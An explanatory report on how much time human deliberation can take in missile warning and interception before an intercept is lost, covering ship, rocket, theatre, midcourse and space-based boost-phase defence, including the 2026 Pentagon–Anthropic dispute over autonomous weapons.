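# Does a delay for human deliberation in missile defence matter?

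## What happens between a missile launch and the decision to respond?

Missile warning means detecting a missile launch, judging what it threatens and telling the people who must act. Missile defence is the attempt to destroy the missile, or the warhead it carries, in flight. Both leave minutes at best and sometimes seconds, and at several points a person can stop to ask whether the attack is real and whether the planned response is the right one. Stopping to check can prevent a wrong response or delay the right one until it is too late, and nobody can be sure at the time which it is doing.

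### The flight

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket with a range of more than 5,500 km. Its engines burn for the first few minutes, and then it coasts to its target. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American Physical Society, gives a flight time of about 40 minutes for an ICBM fired from North Korea at Boston, about 11,000 km away.

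The missile's engines burn for the first three to five minutes, called the boost phase, and infrared satellites in high orbit can see the hot exhaust plume. The main American satellites for this are part of the Space-Based Infrared System, which the United States began deploying in 2011 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Sankaran and Fetter expect space sensors to start tracking a North Korean ICBM within seconds of launch, while Lamb and colleagues expect notice of the launch within a minute.

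Operators can use the missile's plume to estimate its launch point, type and rough destination. The destination is uncertain at first because a ballistic path becomes predictable only after the thrust ends, according to the U.S. Army's 2023 missile defence manual, *FM 3-27*. Until then, commanders see a fan of possible targets on their screens. "That fan narrows pretty fast," an Air Force general said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bullet Vs. Bullet* (2009), but a person who reviews the warning in the second minute still has less information than one who reviews it in the sixth.

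The midcourse phase begins when the engines stop and the plume disappears. The warhead, about a metre long and now cold, coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, though the Army manual gives a maximum of 35, which fits the Boston flight better. The spent final stage, loose insulation and any decoys follow the same path, because a light balloon falls just as a heavy warhead does in a near-vacuum. Ground and ship radars now do most of the tracking. The United States has two forward radars in Japan and large tracking radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland. Two more radars, one on a floating platform in the Pacific and one at Clear, Alaska, are designed specifically to pick out the warhead.

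The terminal phase starts at an altitude of about 100 km, where air begins to slow the incoming objects. It lasts less than a minute according to Lamb and colleagues, but 60 to 120 seconds according to the Army manual, which lists a re-entry speed of more than 14,000 miles per hour.

Forty minutes is a relatively long flight time for a missile. A North Korean missile would take 23 minutes to reach Honolulu, according to the magazine, and a short-range missile flies for about three minutes. A Congressional Research Service paper on nuclear launch authority gives about 30 minutes for a missile from Russian territory and perhaps half that for one from a submarine closer to the American coast.

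### From detection to engagement

The steps after a missile launch are detection, tracking, discrimination, notification, decision and engagement. Several of their definitions come from a US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, which *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines in detail.

Detection means distinguishing a real event from the background. Sun glare and the aurora can resemble a launch in infrared sensor data. Tracking then follows the object and refines its predicted path.

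Discrimination has two meanings in missile defence. For the people who issue warnings, it means separating launches that threaten the United States, its forces or its allies from those that do not. They can often do this early, once the missile's path is clear. For the people who fire interceptors (the missiles that destroy other missiles), it means telling the warhead from the decoys and debris around it, which they may never manage to do. Lamb and colleagues regard this second kind of discrimination as the central unsolved problem of defence against ICBMs.

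At the notification stage, command centres learn who launched what, when and towards where. Someone then has to decide how to respond, and if they choose to shoot, engagement begins.

The United States would intercept the warhead with Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which has 40 interceptors at Fort Greely in Alaska and four at Vandenberg in California. Fire control centres use radar data to predict where the warhead will be and launch one or more interceptors towards that point. Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a 1.4-metre device that destroys its target by colliding with it. About a minute before the collision, the kill vehicle's infrared sensor begins to detect the objects ahead, which appear only as points of light until the last few seconds. Its onboard computer compares the sensor data with stored information about how the warhead should look, combines this with any data sent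 from the ground, selects one object and steers the kill vehicle into it.

So the person who approves a shot approves only the launch. Software makes the final choice of what to hit, far too late for anyone to review it. Approval is also far from a guarantee of success. In 20 tests since 1999, which Lamb and colleagues describe as scripted, the interceptors destroyed their targets 11 times.

### Why a second sensor takes time

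The oldest check in the chain is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar. The United States builds this into the system that tells the President whether an attack is under way. The two kinds of sensor should not fail in the same way. Sunlight on cloud may look like a missile plume to a satellite, but radar will not show a solid object on a ballistic path, and a radar fault produces no heat for a satellite to detect.

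Radar can confirm a satellite's launch report only after a wait, mostly because of geometry. A satellite in high orbit can see the launch site, but a conventional warning radar on the ground cannot see past the horizon. When a missile is 300 km up, which is higher than the Army manual expects it to be when its engines stop, such a radar cannot see it from more than about 1,900 km away. At 1,000 km up, that distance grows to about 3,400 km. The radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain therefore cannot detect a missile launched from deep inside Russia until it is well into its coasting phase, minutes after the satellites first reported it.

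Radars closer to the launch site can confirm a launch sooner. Lamb and colleagues expect both forward radars and satellites to detect a North Korean launch within a minute. That seems optimistic for the radars in Japan, because from 1,000 km away the horizon hides anything lower than about 80 km, but the delay should still be far shorter than in the Russian case. Even without any human hesitation, then, confirmation time varies a good deal with the launch location.

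### Three decisions

A person might review three acts: issuing a warning, firing an interceptor and ordering nuclear retaliation. In the United States, different people have authority over these acts, except that one person has authority over two of them through two separate jobs.

The warning comes from the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command for aerospace defence. US Space Command runs the warning satellites, but NORAD assesses whether a missile threatens North America and tells the leaders of both countries. Commanders elsewhere report on attacks in their own regions, and Strategic Command takes over the assessment if they cannot make it. A warning is the easiest of the three acts to undo. Hayes writes that if a unit watching for regional missile launches sends a false report, it must immediately send a cancellation message and announce the cancellation by voice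 to the commands that received the warning. This withdraws the report but does not undo any action people have already taken in response.

The authority to fire interceptors in defence of the United States belongs to US Northern Command (NORTHCOM), whose commander also commands NORAD. Gen. Glen VanHerck, who then held both posts, said in Breaking Defense's *NORTHCOM's head sets record straight on missile defense boundaries with SPACECOM* (2023) that he assessed the threat as NORAD commander and defended against it as NORTHCOM commander. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca, said NORAD staff stay in the room throughout an engagement but have "no voice" in whether to shoot. NORAD takes charge again afterwards, to see whether anything re-enters the atmosphere.

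Two crews of five soldiers, one in Colorado and one at Fort Greely, Alaska, would carry out the shot, their officers explained in Breaking Defense's *Here's how the soldiers assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles...* (2022). Each crew's director and deputy analyse the situation, speak to a "weapons release authority" and follow Northern Command's current "shot doctrine". Permission passes down through Colorado to Alaska, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command.

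Public accounts differ on how senior the officials involved in the decision to intercept are. The 2009 magazine article gave the Northern Command chief less than 20 minutes, in the Honolulu case, to confer with the Defense Secretary or possibly the President before deciding. In *Missile Defense Reimagined*, Deaile writes of "national leadership" authorising an intercept. Consulting more people takes longer, because each has to be found and briefed.

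An interceptor can't be recovered once it is fired. Each costs about $70 million, and Lamb and colleagues expect the defence to need four or five for every object it cannot rule out as a warhead, so a stock of 44 could run down quickly. If the target turns out to be a decoy or nothing at all, the main loss is the interceptors, which are no longer available to stop other attacks. Shorter-range defences carry a worse risk because they fire at objects flying through the air, which may be aircraft with people aboard.

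Only the President can order nuclear retaliation. If the warning system reported an attack, the President would join an emergency conference with the Defense Secretary, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, hear their assessment and review the options. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President needs no one's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Some analysts estimate that the mechanical steps would leave less than 10 minutes of a 30-minute missile flight for the decision. That figure assumes the President wants the option of launch on warning, which means firing before the attacking warheads land. Unlike a bomber, a nuclear missile cannot be recalled or diverted after launch, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

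### Where the person stands

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves. It has a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and a human out of the loop if it acts and no person can intervene in time. Someone with a stop button but only two seconds to understand the screen is nominally on the loop and may in practice be out of it.

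Human involvement can change during a single engagement. In American defence against ICBMs, a human is in the loop when the interceptor launches but not when the kill vehicle picks its target, half an hour or less later. Stated American policy is stricter for nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions on nuclear use, which covers the warning as well as the order. According to the encyclopaedia article *Nuclear command and control*, a senior defence official told The Washington Post in February 2026 that the policy still held for decisions on whether to use nuclear weapons.

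Commanders can do some of the deliberating before a launch. Pre-authorisation gives a crew advance permission to fire in cases that meet stated conditions. The crew then only has to establish that the conditions hold, which takes less time than deciding whether to shoot at all, but whoever wrote the conditions has judged the attack without seeing it. Officers also prepare less formally in any crisis by studying an adversary's forces and intentions for days or weeks beforehand. As the general quoted earlier put it, "Having a man in the loop started long before that missile was launched." That preparation helps most when someone sees the launch coming, and solid-fuelled missiles on mobile launchers give much less notice than the liquid-fuelled ones he had in mind.

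### Two ways to be wrong

A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not happening. A miss is a real attack that nobody reports or nobody engages. In its instruction, Strategic Command treats both as errors, but uses the stronger term "mission failure" for failing to release a report of a real missile event.

An operator who demands stronger evidence before reporting a launch will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real launches. The instruction describes this trade-off as adjustable, and adds that the potential for mistaken reports "can never be eliminated". Human review adds another filter with the same trade-off. A good reviewer removes false alarms that the sensors and software let through, but can add misses by dismissing a real attack or by recognising it too late to act.

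For an interceptor, the Army manual calls that time the target engagement window, the period between the earliest and latest moments at which a given weapon can launch against a given target. A review that finishes before the window opens uses up none of it. One that finishes partway through may leave too little time for a second shot, and if it finishes after the window closes, the interceptor can no longer hit the target.

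## How many seconds can a human review use before an interception is lost?

Sometimes a person can think for free, because the interceptor could not usefully leave yet anyway. The measure of that free time is slack, the time left for a decision after subtracting the steps that nobody can skip:

*slack = last useful moment of intercept − (detection + tracking + interceptor flight)*

Every term counts from the same starting point, either the launch or the moment the missile comes into view. The last useful moment to intercept is some time before impact, because debris from a missile that breaks up too close can still hit the target. If slack is positive, a person can use all of it and the interceptor will still arrive in time. If it is zero, the system has to fire as soon as it has a good track. If it is negative, the defence cannot make the intercept even without human review.

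### A missile just above the sea

Sea-skimming anti-ship missiles are the simplest case, because the horizon hides them until they are close. The radar horizon in kilometres is commonly approximated as 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's and the missile's heights in metres. A radar 20 m above the sea first sees a missile flying at 5 m when it is about 28 km away. The missile covers that distance in about 92 seconds at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, or about 28 seconds at 1,000 m/s.

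Those totals include the system's reaction time and the interceptor's flight time, which a human review can't use. Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* uses a reaction time of 10 seconds between detection and launch in its examples. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives the Sea Sparrow, long a standard NATO missile for defending ships, a best intercept range of 1.5 to 6.5 km and a flight time of 6 to 25 seconds. The slower attacker reaches the 1.5 km mark 87 seconds after it appears, which leaves 87 − 10 − 6 = 71 seconds for review. The faster one reaches it in 26 seconds, which leaves 10 seconds.

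A captain would rather stop the missile at 6.5 km, where the debris falls well short of the ship and there is time for another try. That leaves 35 seconds for review against the slow missile. Against the fast one, the margin is minus 14 seconds, so even if the ship fired with no review, the missile would pass the 6.5 km mark before a Sea Sparrow could get there.

A review can also do harm without losing the interception, because each second of delay means the interceptor meets the missile closer to the ship. In one of Boord and Hoffman's examples, a radar detects a missile at 56 km, the reaction time is 10 seconds, and the missile and interceptor both fly at the speed of sound. They meet 26 km from the ship, or about 11 km if the missile flies three times as fast. Adding a 10-second human review would reduce those distances to roughly 24 km and 9 km.

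Better equipment can make up for the time a review takes. Tripling the interceptor's speed in the first example moves the collision out to 39 km, which more than offsets the delay. Raising the radar from 20 m to 80 m would let it detect the sea-skimmer at 46 km and increase the slack against the fast missile from 10 seconds to 28. Boord and Hoffman point out that ships have little room to do this, since a radar can only go as high as the mast.

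In January 2024 a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of an American destroyer, according to Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*. A missile travelling at 300 m/s covers that distance in about six seconds.

### Rockets and theatre missiles

Lt. Col. Levi Itach, head of the Israeli army's early warning branch, described the timing of a short-range rocket attack in The Times of Israel's *IDF officer lays out Code Red siren dilemmas*. A Grad rocket with a 40 km range flies for two minutes. Itach's soldiers learn of the launch after five seconds, and by then they know the object is not a flock of birds or a crop-duster. Five seconds later, more radars have narrowed the area where it could land.

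If we assume that an interceptor flies for 20 seconds and has to hit the rocket at least 10 seconds before impact, 80 of the 110 seconds are left before it must launch (110 − 10 − 20 = 80). A rocket aimed at a town near the launch site leaves far less time. People in Israel may have only 15 to 90 seconds to reach shelter once the sirens start, depending on how far they live from Gaza, according to DW's *How Israel's air defense system works*.

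The same calculation works for a warning, with the time people need to reach shelter replacing the interceptor's flight time. Residents get 45 seconds in the Grad case, so the siren has to sound within 75 seconds of launch, which is 65 seconds after the second batch of radar data. Waiting has some value here because the predicted impact area keeps shrinking as the rocket climbs, so a later siren sends fewer people running unnecessarily. Itach asks, "Where do you cut it off?" and points out that an 80-year-old and a five-year-old may need different amounts of time.

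Theatre ballistic missiles, the kind that threaten forces and allies in a region, fly for 15 minutes or less and burn their engines for up to two minutes. *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), a study by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, gives both figures. The US Army's THAAD system can hit warheads 40 to 50 km up, according to Lamb and colleagues. This example assumes a 15-minute flight in which a forward radar has a firm track at 130 seconds, 10 seconds after the engines stop. It also assumes that the interceptor needs a minute to reach the warhead and hits it at 870 seconds, half a minute before it would have landed. Human review could then use up to 870 − 130 − 60 = 680 seconds.

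In a five-minute flight the same subtractions leave only 80 seconds. The flight is a third as long but the slack is about an eighth, because the fixed steps do not shrink to match. (The real figure would be somewhat better, since shorter-range missiles usually burn for less time.)

Much of the spare time in the longer flight is spent waiting, because a terminal battery cannot reach the warhead until the end of its flight. A ten-minute discussion therefore delays nothing if it finishes before the battery must fire. But the battery will probably get to fire only one interceptor, or a couple close together.

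All of this depends on someone tracking the missile early. In Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*, Cmdr. Jeremy Robertson, who commanded the destroyer against Houthi anti-ship ballistic missiles, put the time available at "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. Ballistic missiles generally fly for longer than that, so much of each flight was presumably over before the crew had anything to act on. A missile's published flight time can therefore overstate the time a crew has to respond.

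### An intercontinental missile in midcourse

The National Research Council's study gives a timeline for a longer flight, that of a hypothetical ICBM from the Middle East to the American East Coast, which takes 2,050 seconds, or just over 34 minutes. A satellite reports the launch at 30 seconds, and a radar in Azerbaijan starts tracking at 125. The engines stop at 180 seconds, and the first interceptor leaves a base in Poland 10 seconds later.

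That interceptor reaches the warhead at 516 seconds. If it fails, another from Poland arrives at 742 seconds, and two from Maine at 1,381 and 1,682 seconds. The warhead drops too low to intercept at 2,021 seconds, so more than five minutes remain after the fourth attempt. The United States never built this system, but the geometry and flight times are still useful.

The fourth interceptor flies for 271 seconds. If the defence wanted only one late shot of that kind, the slack would be 2,021 − 190 − 271, or about 1,560 seconds. That is 26 minutes. For two late shots, one after the other, it would be about 21 minutes. Against a single missile, then, a two-minute review is affordable. (An interceptor aimed at the missile while its engines burn has far less time.)

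The four-shot schedule tolerates much less delay. The second interceptor launches 10 seconds after the first one's attempt, and the third and fourth each launch 20 seconds after radar has checked the previous result. Someone could take many minutes to decide whether to open fire and then have only 20 seconds to decide whether to fire again. A two-minute delay at the start would probably also rule out one of the shots from Poland, because the warhead passes close by and a late interceptor would have to chase it.

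### The second shot goes first

In "shoot, look, shoot", the defence fires once, checks the result and fires again only if needed. This requires time for two interceptor flights and a check between them, so it leaves less time for human review than a single shot does. As a review gets longer, the defence usually loses the chance to fire again after a miss before it loses the chance to fire at all.

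The American homeland missile defence system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests, or 55%. If each shot has that chance of success and the shots are independent, two shots both miss about 20% of the time (0.45 × 0.45), so at least one hits about 80% of the time. A delay that leaves time for only one shot cuts the chance of stopping the warhead from about 80% to 55%, even though an interceptor still launches and the operators may feel that they acted in time.

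The 80% figure assumes that the two shots fail independently. Lamb and colleagues warn that extra interceptors do not help when the cause of failure is a shared design flaw or a decoy that fools every kill vehicle. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 attacks no interceptor of this type could succeed. For a single shot's overall success rate to stay at 55%, each shot must succeed about 69% of the time in the other 80. Two shots then stop about 72% of warheads, and losing one lowers that by 17 percentage points instead of 25. A delay that removes the second shot therefore does less harm as more failures share a cause, and would do none if all of them did.

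A defence that has no time to check whether one interceptor hit before firing the next can still fire several at once. If each interceptor's chance of hitting is independent, four fired together have the same 96% chance of stopping a warhead as up to four fired in sequence. But a sequence stops at the first hit and uses 1.7 interceptors on average, so a stock of 44 would cover about 25 warheads, compared with 11 if they are fired in fours. Part of the harm from delay may therefore come later, when no interceptors are left for the next missile.

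Much of this may not apply to the present American system. Lamb and colleagues report that nobody has tested it in shoot-look-shoot mode, and they doubt that its sensors can reliably confirm that a warhead has been destroyed. Time to look before firing again is of little use to an operator who cannot tell whether the first shot worked.

There is also an argument for firing early and continuing the review after launch. The National Research Council's committee criticised planners for being reluctant to launch an interceptor before they were confident about what they were shooting at. In its timeline, the first kill vehicle observes the objects around the warhead almost three minutes before it arrives, and can send back what it observes to help with the next shot. The committee also wanted a radio link that could carry "override commands" to an interceptor in flight. A person could then keep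 reviewing for the several minutes the interceptor takes to arrive, and call it off if the alarm proved false. A mistake would waste one interceptor, which seems reasonable against one or two missiles but a poor trade against a cloud of decoys.

### When decisions queue

So far each person has had one missile to consider. If ten arrive together and one person takes two minutes over each, the tenth waits 20 minutes for a decision. In the ICBM example, that leaves barely enough time for a second shot at it. With 20 missiles, the last seven would run out of slack before anyone had considered them, because most of their 34-minute flight would have been spent reviewing the others.

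Missiles that arrive one behind another cause a slower version of the same problem. Suppose slow sea-skimmers appear every 10 seconds and each review takes 15. The backlog grows by five seconds per missile, and the thirteenth is the first to use up its 71 seconds of slack. A crew could handle the first twelve with no obvious sign that the next would get through.

Interceptions can be delayed by equipment as well as by human review. Hyer, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, lists the interval between successive firings, along with tracking range and reaction time, among the things that analysts of ship defence should measure. Many ships also have few fire-control channels, the radar links that guide interceptors to their targets, as Ousborne noted in 1993 in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*. Attackers can exploit this by timing their missiles to arrive together.

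The slowest step limits how quickly a ship can fire at successive targets. If its launcher can fire every five seconds and nothing else limits it, the ship has time to fire at 15 slow sea-skimmers that appear at once, but a 10-second review of each would cut that to seven. But if each interception occupies the ship's only guidance channel for 15 seconds, the crew can review the next target while the channel is busy. Reviews after the first then add almost no delay, so removing the human reviewer would barely speed up the defence.

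A commander can decide once that an attack is under way and release fire against everything that fits the pattern, rather than judge each missile separately. This works less well when some tracks could be aircraft, or when interceptors are scarce and the crew has to choose which missiles to engage. An Iron Dome operator told Israel Today that with many rockets in the air, soldiers "must decide in a flash" which ones to shoot down, because wasting interceptors on stray rockets leaves fewer for those heading towards towns.

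There is little evidence on how any of this works in a large attack. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, says in *Missile Defense System (MDS)* that the homeland system has demonstrated an ability to defend against "a small number" of missiles with simple countermeasures. It says the regional systems have demonstrated somewhat more, including defense against representative raids by short-range missiles. But it still wants independent checks on whether the models used in testing can represent realistic raid sizes.

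### Deciding before the attack

The National Research Council's study sets out which decisions pre-authorisation could let people make before time is short. Before an attack, the senior commander sets the rules of engagement and the order in which to protect cities, bases and other assets. A battle manager chooses how many interceptors to fire at each target, and authorises the batteries to engage once forward radars have verified the threat. When a missile comes, the battery's crew doesn't have to decide whether to use an interceptor to defend the city it is heading for.

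Much of this preparation can go into software. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that by 2009 the Missile Defense Agency had worked out more than 50 engagement scenarios for its computers to sort through. Ousborne likewise wanted ships' crews to manage their weapons through doctrine set in advance, because they could not expect to react to each threat in real time.

A military can settle its firing doctrine beforehand, but it cannot decide beforehand whether a particular object meets its conditions for firing. That judgement may take a few seconds for a ballistic missile on a steep path. For a low, fast track near an airport, it may be the whole problem, and settling the doctrine early does not shorten it.

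Cowen and Williams prefer "management by consent", with a human in the loop, to "management by exception", with a human on the loop, in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (2021). They argue that consent keeps the operator engaged, but make an allowance for cases when the time available is close to zero. The Sea Sparrow's automatic fire control already works by exception, with a crew there only to intervene. That arrangement is sensible against the 1,000 m/s missile, but speed alone does not justify it against the 300 m/s missile, which leaves more than a minute of slack.

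Engineers can sometimes make time for a human review more easily than planners can give the review up. The few minutes gained this way far exceed any time a faster operator could save. The American homeland interceptor used to burn all three of its rocket stages before it could release the kill vehicle. In a December 2023 test, the Missile Defense Agency showed that it could use either two stages or three. The agency's director, Lt. Gen. Heath Collins, said this gained "minutes of additional intercept space, decision space", according to GovExec's *Missile threats are proliferating* (2024). Remote sensors offer ships a similar gain. Letting an Aegis ship fire on data from distant radars increases the area it can defend sevenfold, an agency director told Congress in testimony quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2025).

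The table applies the estimates above to reviews of three lengths. Total time runs from launch, or from first radar contact for the sea-skimmers. Slack is for a single shot unless marked otherwise. Every row except the last has one attacking missile.

| System and threat | Total time | Slack | 10 s review | 30 s review | 120 s review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea Sparrow, sea-skimmer at 300 m/s | 92 s | 71 s (35 s for two shots) | No loss | Second shot barely survives | Ship already hit |
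| Sea Sparrow, sea-skimmer at 1,000 m/s | 28 s | 10 s | Uses all the slack | Ship already hit | Ship already hit |
| Rocket defence, 40 km Grad | 120 s | About 80 s | No loss | No loss | Rocket has landed |
| Destroyer, Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile | 9–20 s for the crew's whole engagement | Under 20 s | Intercept doubtful | Intercept lost | Intercept lost |
| Terminal defence, five-minute theatre missile | 300 s | About 80 s | No loss | No loss | Intercept lost |
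| Terminal defence, 15-minute theatre missile | 900 s | About 680 s | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Midcourse defence, one ICBM | 2,050 s | About 1,560 s (1,260 s for two late shots) | No loss | No loss with two late shots | No loss with two late shots; a four-shot plan probably loses one |
| Midcourse defence, ten ICBMs reviewed in turn | 2,050 s each | As above, shared by the queue | Tenth waits 100 s | Tenth waits 300 s | Tenth waits 1,200 s and barely keeps a second shot |

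## Can a person approve a shot from space against a missile that is still climbing?

This question became public in 2026 through a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. They were negotiating terms of use, and Anthropic does not allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons. In early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company would refuse if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could help stop them.

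*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported conflicting accounts of Amodei's answer. People familiar with the administration said he told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have let its models "support missile defense and similar uses".

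Michael gave his own version on a podcast in March 2026, covered in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In his scenario, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes", while an autonomous response carries little risk "because it's in space". He also said Anthropic had offered him exceptions for this case and for drone swarms, which he turned down because he could not predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. Both sides therefore agree that Anthropic was willing to allow missile defence. They still dispute what Amodei answered in December, and the contract failed over who decides which uses are acceptable.

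Michael's 90 seconds fits the part of the boost phase left after sensors detect the missile. It can't be the whole flight, because a missile from China would take roughly half an hour to reach the American mainland. Michael linked the scenario to Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Its most contentious part is the space-based interceptor, which would wait in orbit and hit missiles while their engines are still burning.

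### The first 150 seconds

A climbing missile is an attractive target because its plume is bright and it has usually not yet released its warheads or any decoys. The defence therefore doesn't have to tell warheads from decoys, as it must in midcourse interception. Gen. Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, said of space-based interceptors that "we want them in [the] boost phase", according to TWZ's *Putting Missile Interceptors In Space Critical To Defending U.S. Citizens* (2025).

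Lamb and colleagues found that every safe place on land, at sea or in the air is too far away for an interceptor to reach a solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 fired from the north of North Korea in time to protect Boston, even with no time set aside for a decision. Interceptors in orbit can pass close enough, but because they circle the Earth, nearly all of them are out of range at any moment. The defence therefore needs a great many to have one within reach.

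Frederick Lamb, who chaired that study, gave newer figures in a conference abstract, *The "Golden Dome"* (Lamb, 2026). A solid-fuelled ICBM typically burns for about 170 seconds, but one launched from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after burning for only 150. Even an automatic defence probably could not fire until 45 seconds after ignition. It would usually need another 30 seconds or more to establish that the rocket is an ICBM on an attack trajectory.

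Satellites may not see a missile's plume until it has climbed above the cloud tops, at around 7 km, which accounts for about 30 of the 45 seconds for a solid-fuelled missile. Working out where it is going takes the other 15. For a slower liquid-fuelled missile, these steps take 45 and 20 seconds.

If the defence has to hit the missile within 150 seconds of launch, an interceptor fired automatically has 105 seconds to reach it. A 30-second assessment reduces that to 75 seconds. Lamb calculates that defending the continental United States against one solid-fuelled ICBM would require 4,000 interceptors in orbit if the system allows those 30 seconds and assigns one interceptor to each missile. Ten missiles launched together would require 40,000.

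### The price of thinking longer

In the earlier examples, the geometry determined the slack. Here designers can add slack by putting more interceptors in orbit. The nearest one is then closer to the missile and needs less time to reach it, so a person can take longer to approve the shot.

A rough estimate of the price starts with the area an interceptor can cover. If it flies for *t* seconds at speed *v*, it can reach anything within a circle of radius *vt*, whose area is π(*vt*)². Halving the flight time cuts that area to a quarter, so the defence needs four times as many interceptors to keep one within reach:

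*number needed ∝ 1 / (flight time)²*

Doubling the assessment from 30 seconds to 60 reduces the interceptor's flight time from 75 seconds to 45. The number of interceptors needed then rises by a factor of (75/45)², or about 2.8, from Lamb's 4,000 to roughly 11,000. Starlink, the largest existing satellite constellation, has about 10,500 satellites.

The inverse-square rule is a simplification, mainly because it assumes that an interceptor reaches full speed at once. Lamb and colleagues modelled the problem in more detail in 2025. They assumed that the defence could hit a Hwasong-18 as late as 165 seconds after launch, so a 30-second decision cuts the interceptor's flight from 120 seconds to 90. Under the rule, the defence would then need 1.8 times as many interceptors, but in their model the number rises from 1,600 to 3,600, which is 2.25 times as many.

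Acceleration explains much of the gap. Their interceptor averages 10 g and takes about 41 seconds to reach 4 km/s. In that time it covers half the distance it would at full speed, so any flight longer than that effectively loses about 20 seconds. With that correction, the rule predicts an increase by a factor of about 2.05. The remaining difference may come from rounding or details of the model. For the 60-second assessment, the correction raises the factor from 2.8 to 4.9.

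The table shows both versions for a missile that the defence must hit by 150 seconds. The figures are scaled so that a 30-second assessment requires Lamb's 4,000 interceptors.

| Time to assess | Flight time left | Interceptors, if at full speed at once | Interceptors, allowing for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 s | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| 15 s | 90 s | 2,800 | 2,500 |
| 30 s | 75 s | 4,000 | 4,000 |
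| 45 s | 60 s | 6,300 | 7,600 |
| 60 s | 45 s | 11,100 | 19,700 |

The last row is sensitive to the deadline. If the defence can wait until 165 seconds to hit the missile, a 60-second assessment multiplies the size of the constellation by 2.3 in the simple version and 3.1 in the corrected one. Either way, each extra second of assessment enlarges the constellation by more than the one before. With the 150-second deadline, a 90-second assessment is unworkable because it would leave the interceptor only 15 seconds, in which it would travel about 11 km.

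Lamb and colleagues also estimate that a 400-interceptor system would cost $8 billion to $13 billion, or about $20 million to $32 million per interceptor. At that price, the 2,000 extra interceptors needed to allow 30 seconds for a decision against one Hwasong-18 would cost $40 billion to $65 billion, well over $1 billion for each second. Those prices come from a 2012 study, and the group accepts that cheap commercial launches could cut them by a factor of ten or more. But satellites in such low orbits last about five years, according to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), so the operator would have to keep paying to replace about a fifth of them every year.

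The number of extra interceptors needed to give a person time to decide depends heavily on the missile. North Korea's older liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, and the defence can fire at 65 seconds and hit as late as 285. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision raises the number of interceptors needed from 400 to only 500 for one missile, and from 4,000 to 5,500 for ten. By the corrected rule, a full minute would only about double the constellation. A country that had already decided to pay for the defence could reasonably include a human decision against this missile.

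At the other extreme, a missile can be built to burn out fast. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 estimate by the physicist Richard Garwin that a solid-fuelled ICBM could burn for just 100 seconds with about 5 per cent extra weight. A 30-second assessment would then leave the interceptor 25 seconds, enough to travel about 31 km. Firing automatically would extend its reach to about 140 km, which is still tiny compared with the size of the Earth. So automation helps most against missiles with intermediate burn times, roughly two and a half to three minutes. Many current solid-fuelled ICBMs burn for that long, but an adversary can build new ones that burn out faster.

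Better sensors might relieve some of this. If the defence had a firm track at 30 seconds instead of 45, a person could have the extra 15 seconds to decide without any more satellites. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that improved sensors and machine learning might speed up tracking, though nobody has yet measured by how much. Planners could instead use the 15 seconds to make the constellation smaller, and the public estimates suggest that they would be strongly tempted to do so.

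Stein and colleagues tested "release times" of 15, 30 and 45 seconds between the missile's launch and the interceptor's. Against a 100-second missile, each extra 15 seconds roughly doubled the size of the constellation, a steeper increase than the inverse-square rule would give. They say the 15-second case leaves functionally no decision time, and they infer from their own modelling that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumed a release time close to that in its May 2026 estimate. Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, gives the CBO's figure as about 7,800 interceptors against ten ICBMs, compared with Lamb's 40,000. The two estimates surely differ in other ways, but someone who reads only the lower one could easily miss that it probably leaves no time for a person to approve the shot.

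### The case for full automation

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, has argued that all of Golden Dome's command and control must be fully autonomous, citing the timelines of hypersonic salvos and massed attacks (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). For the boost phase, the arithmetic above supports her. A person who has to understand a screen, consult someone and press a button will not reliably do it in 30 seconds, and each second allowed for the attempt increases the number of satellites needed.

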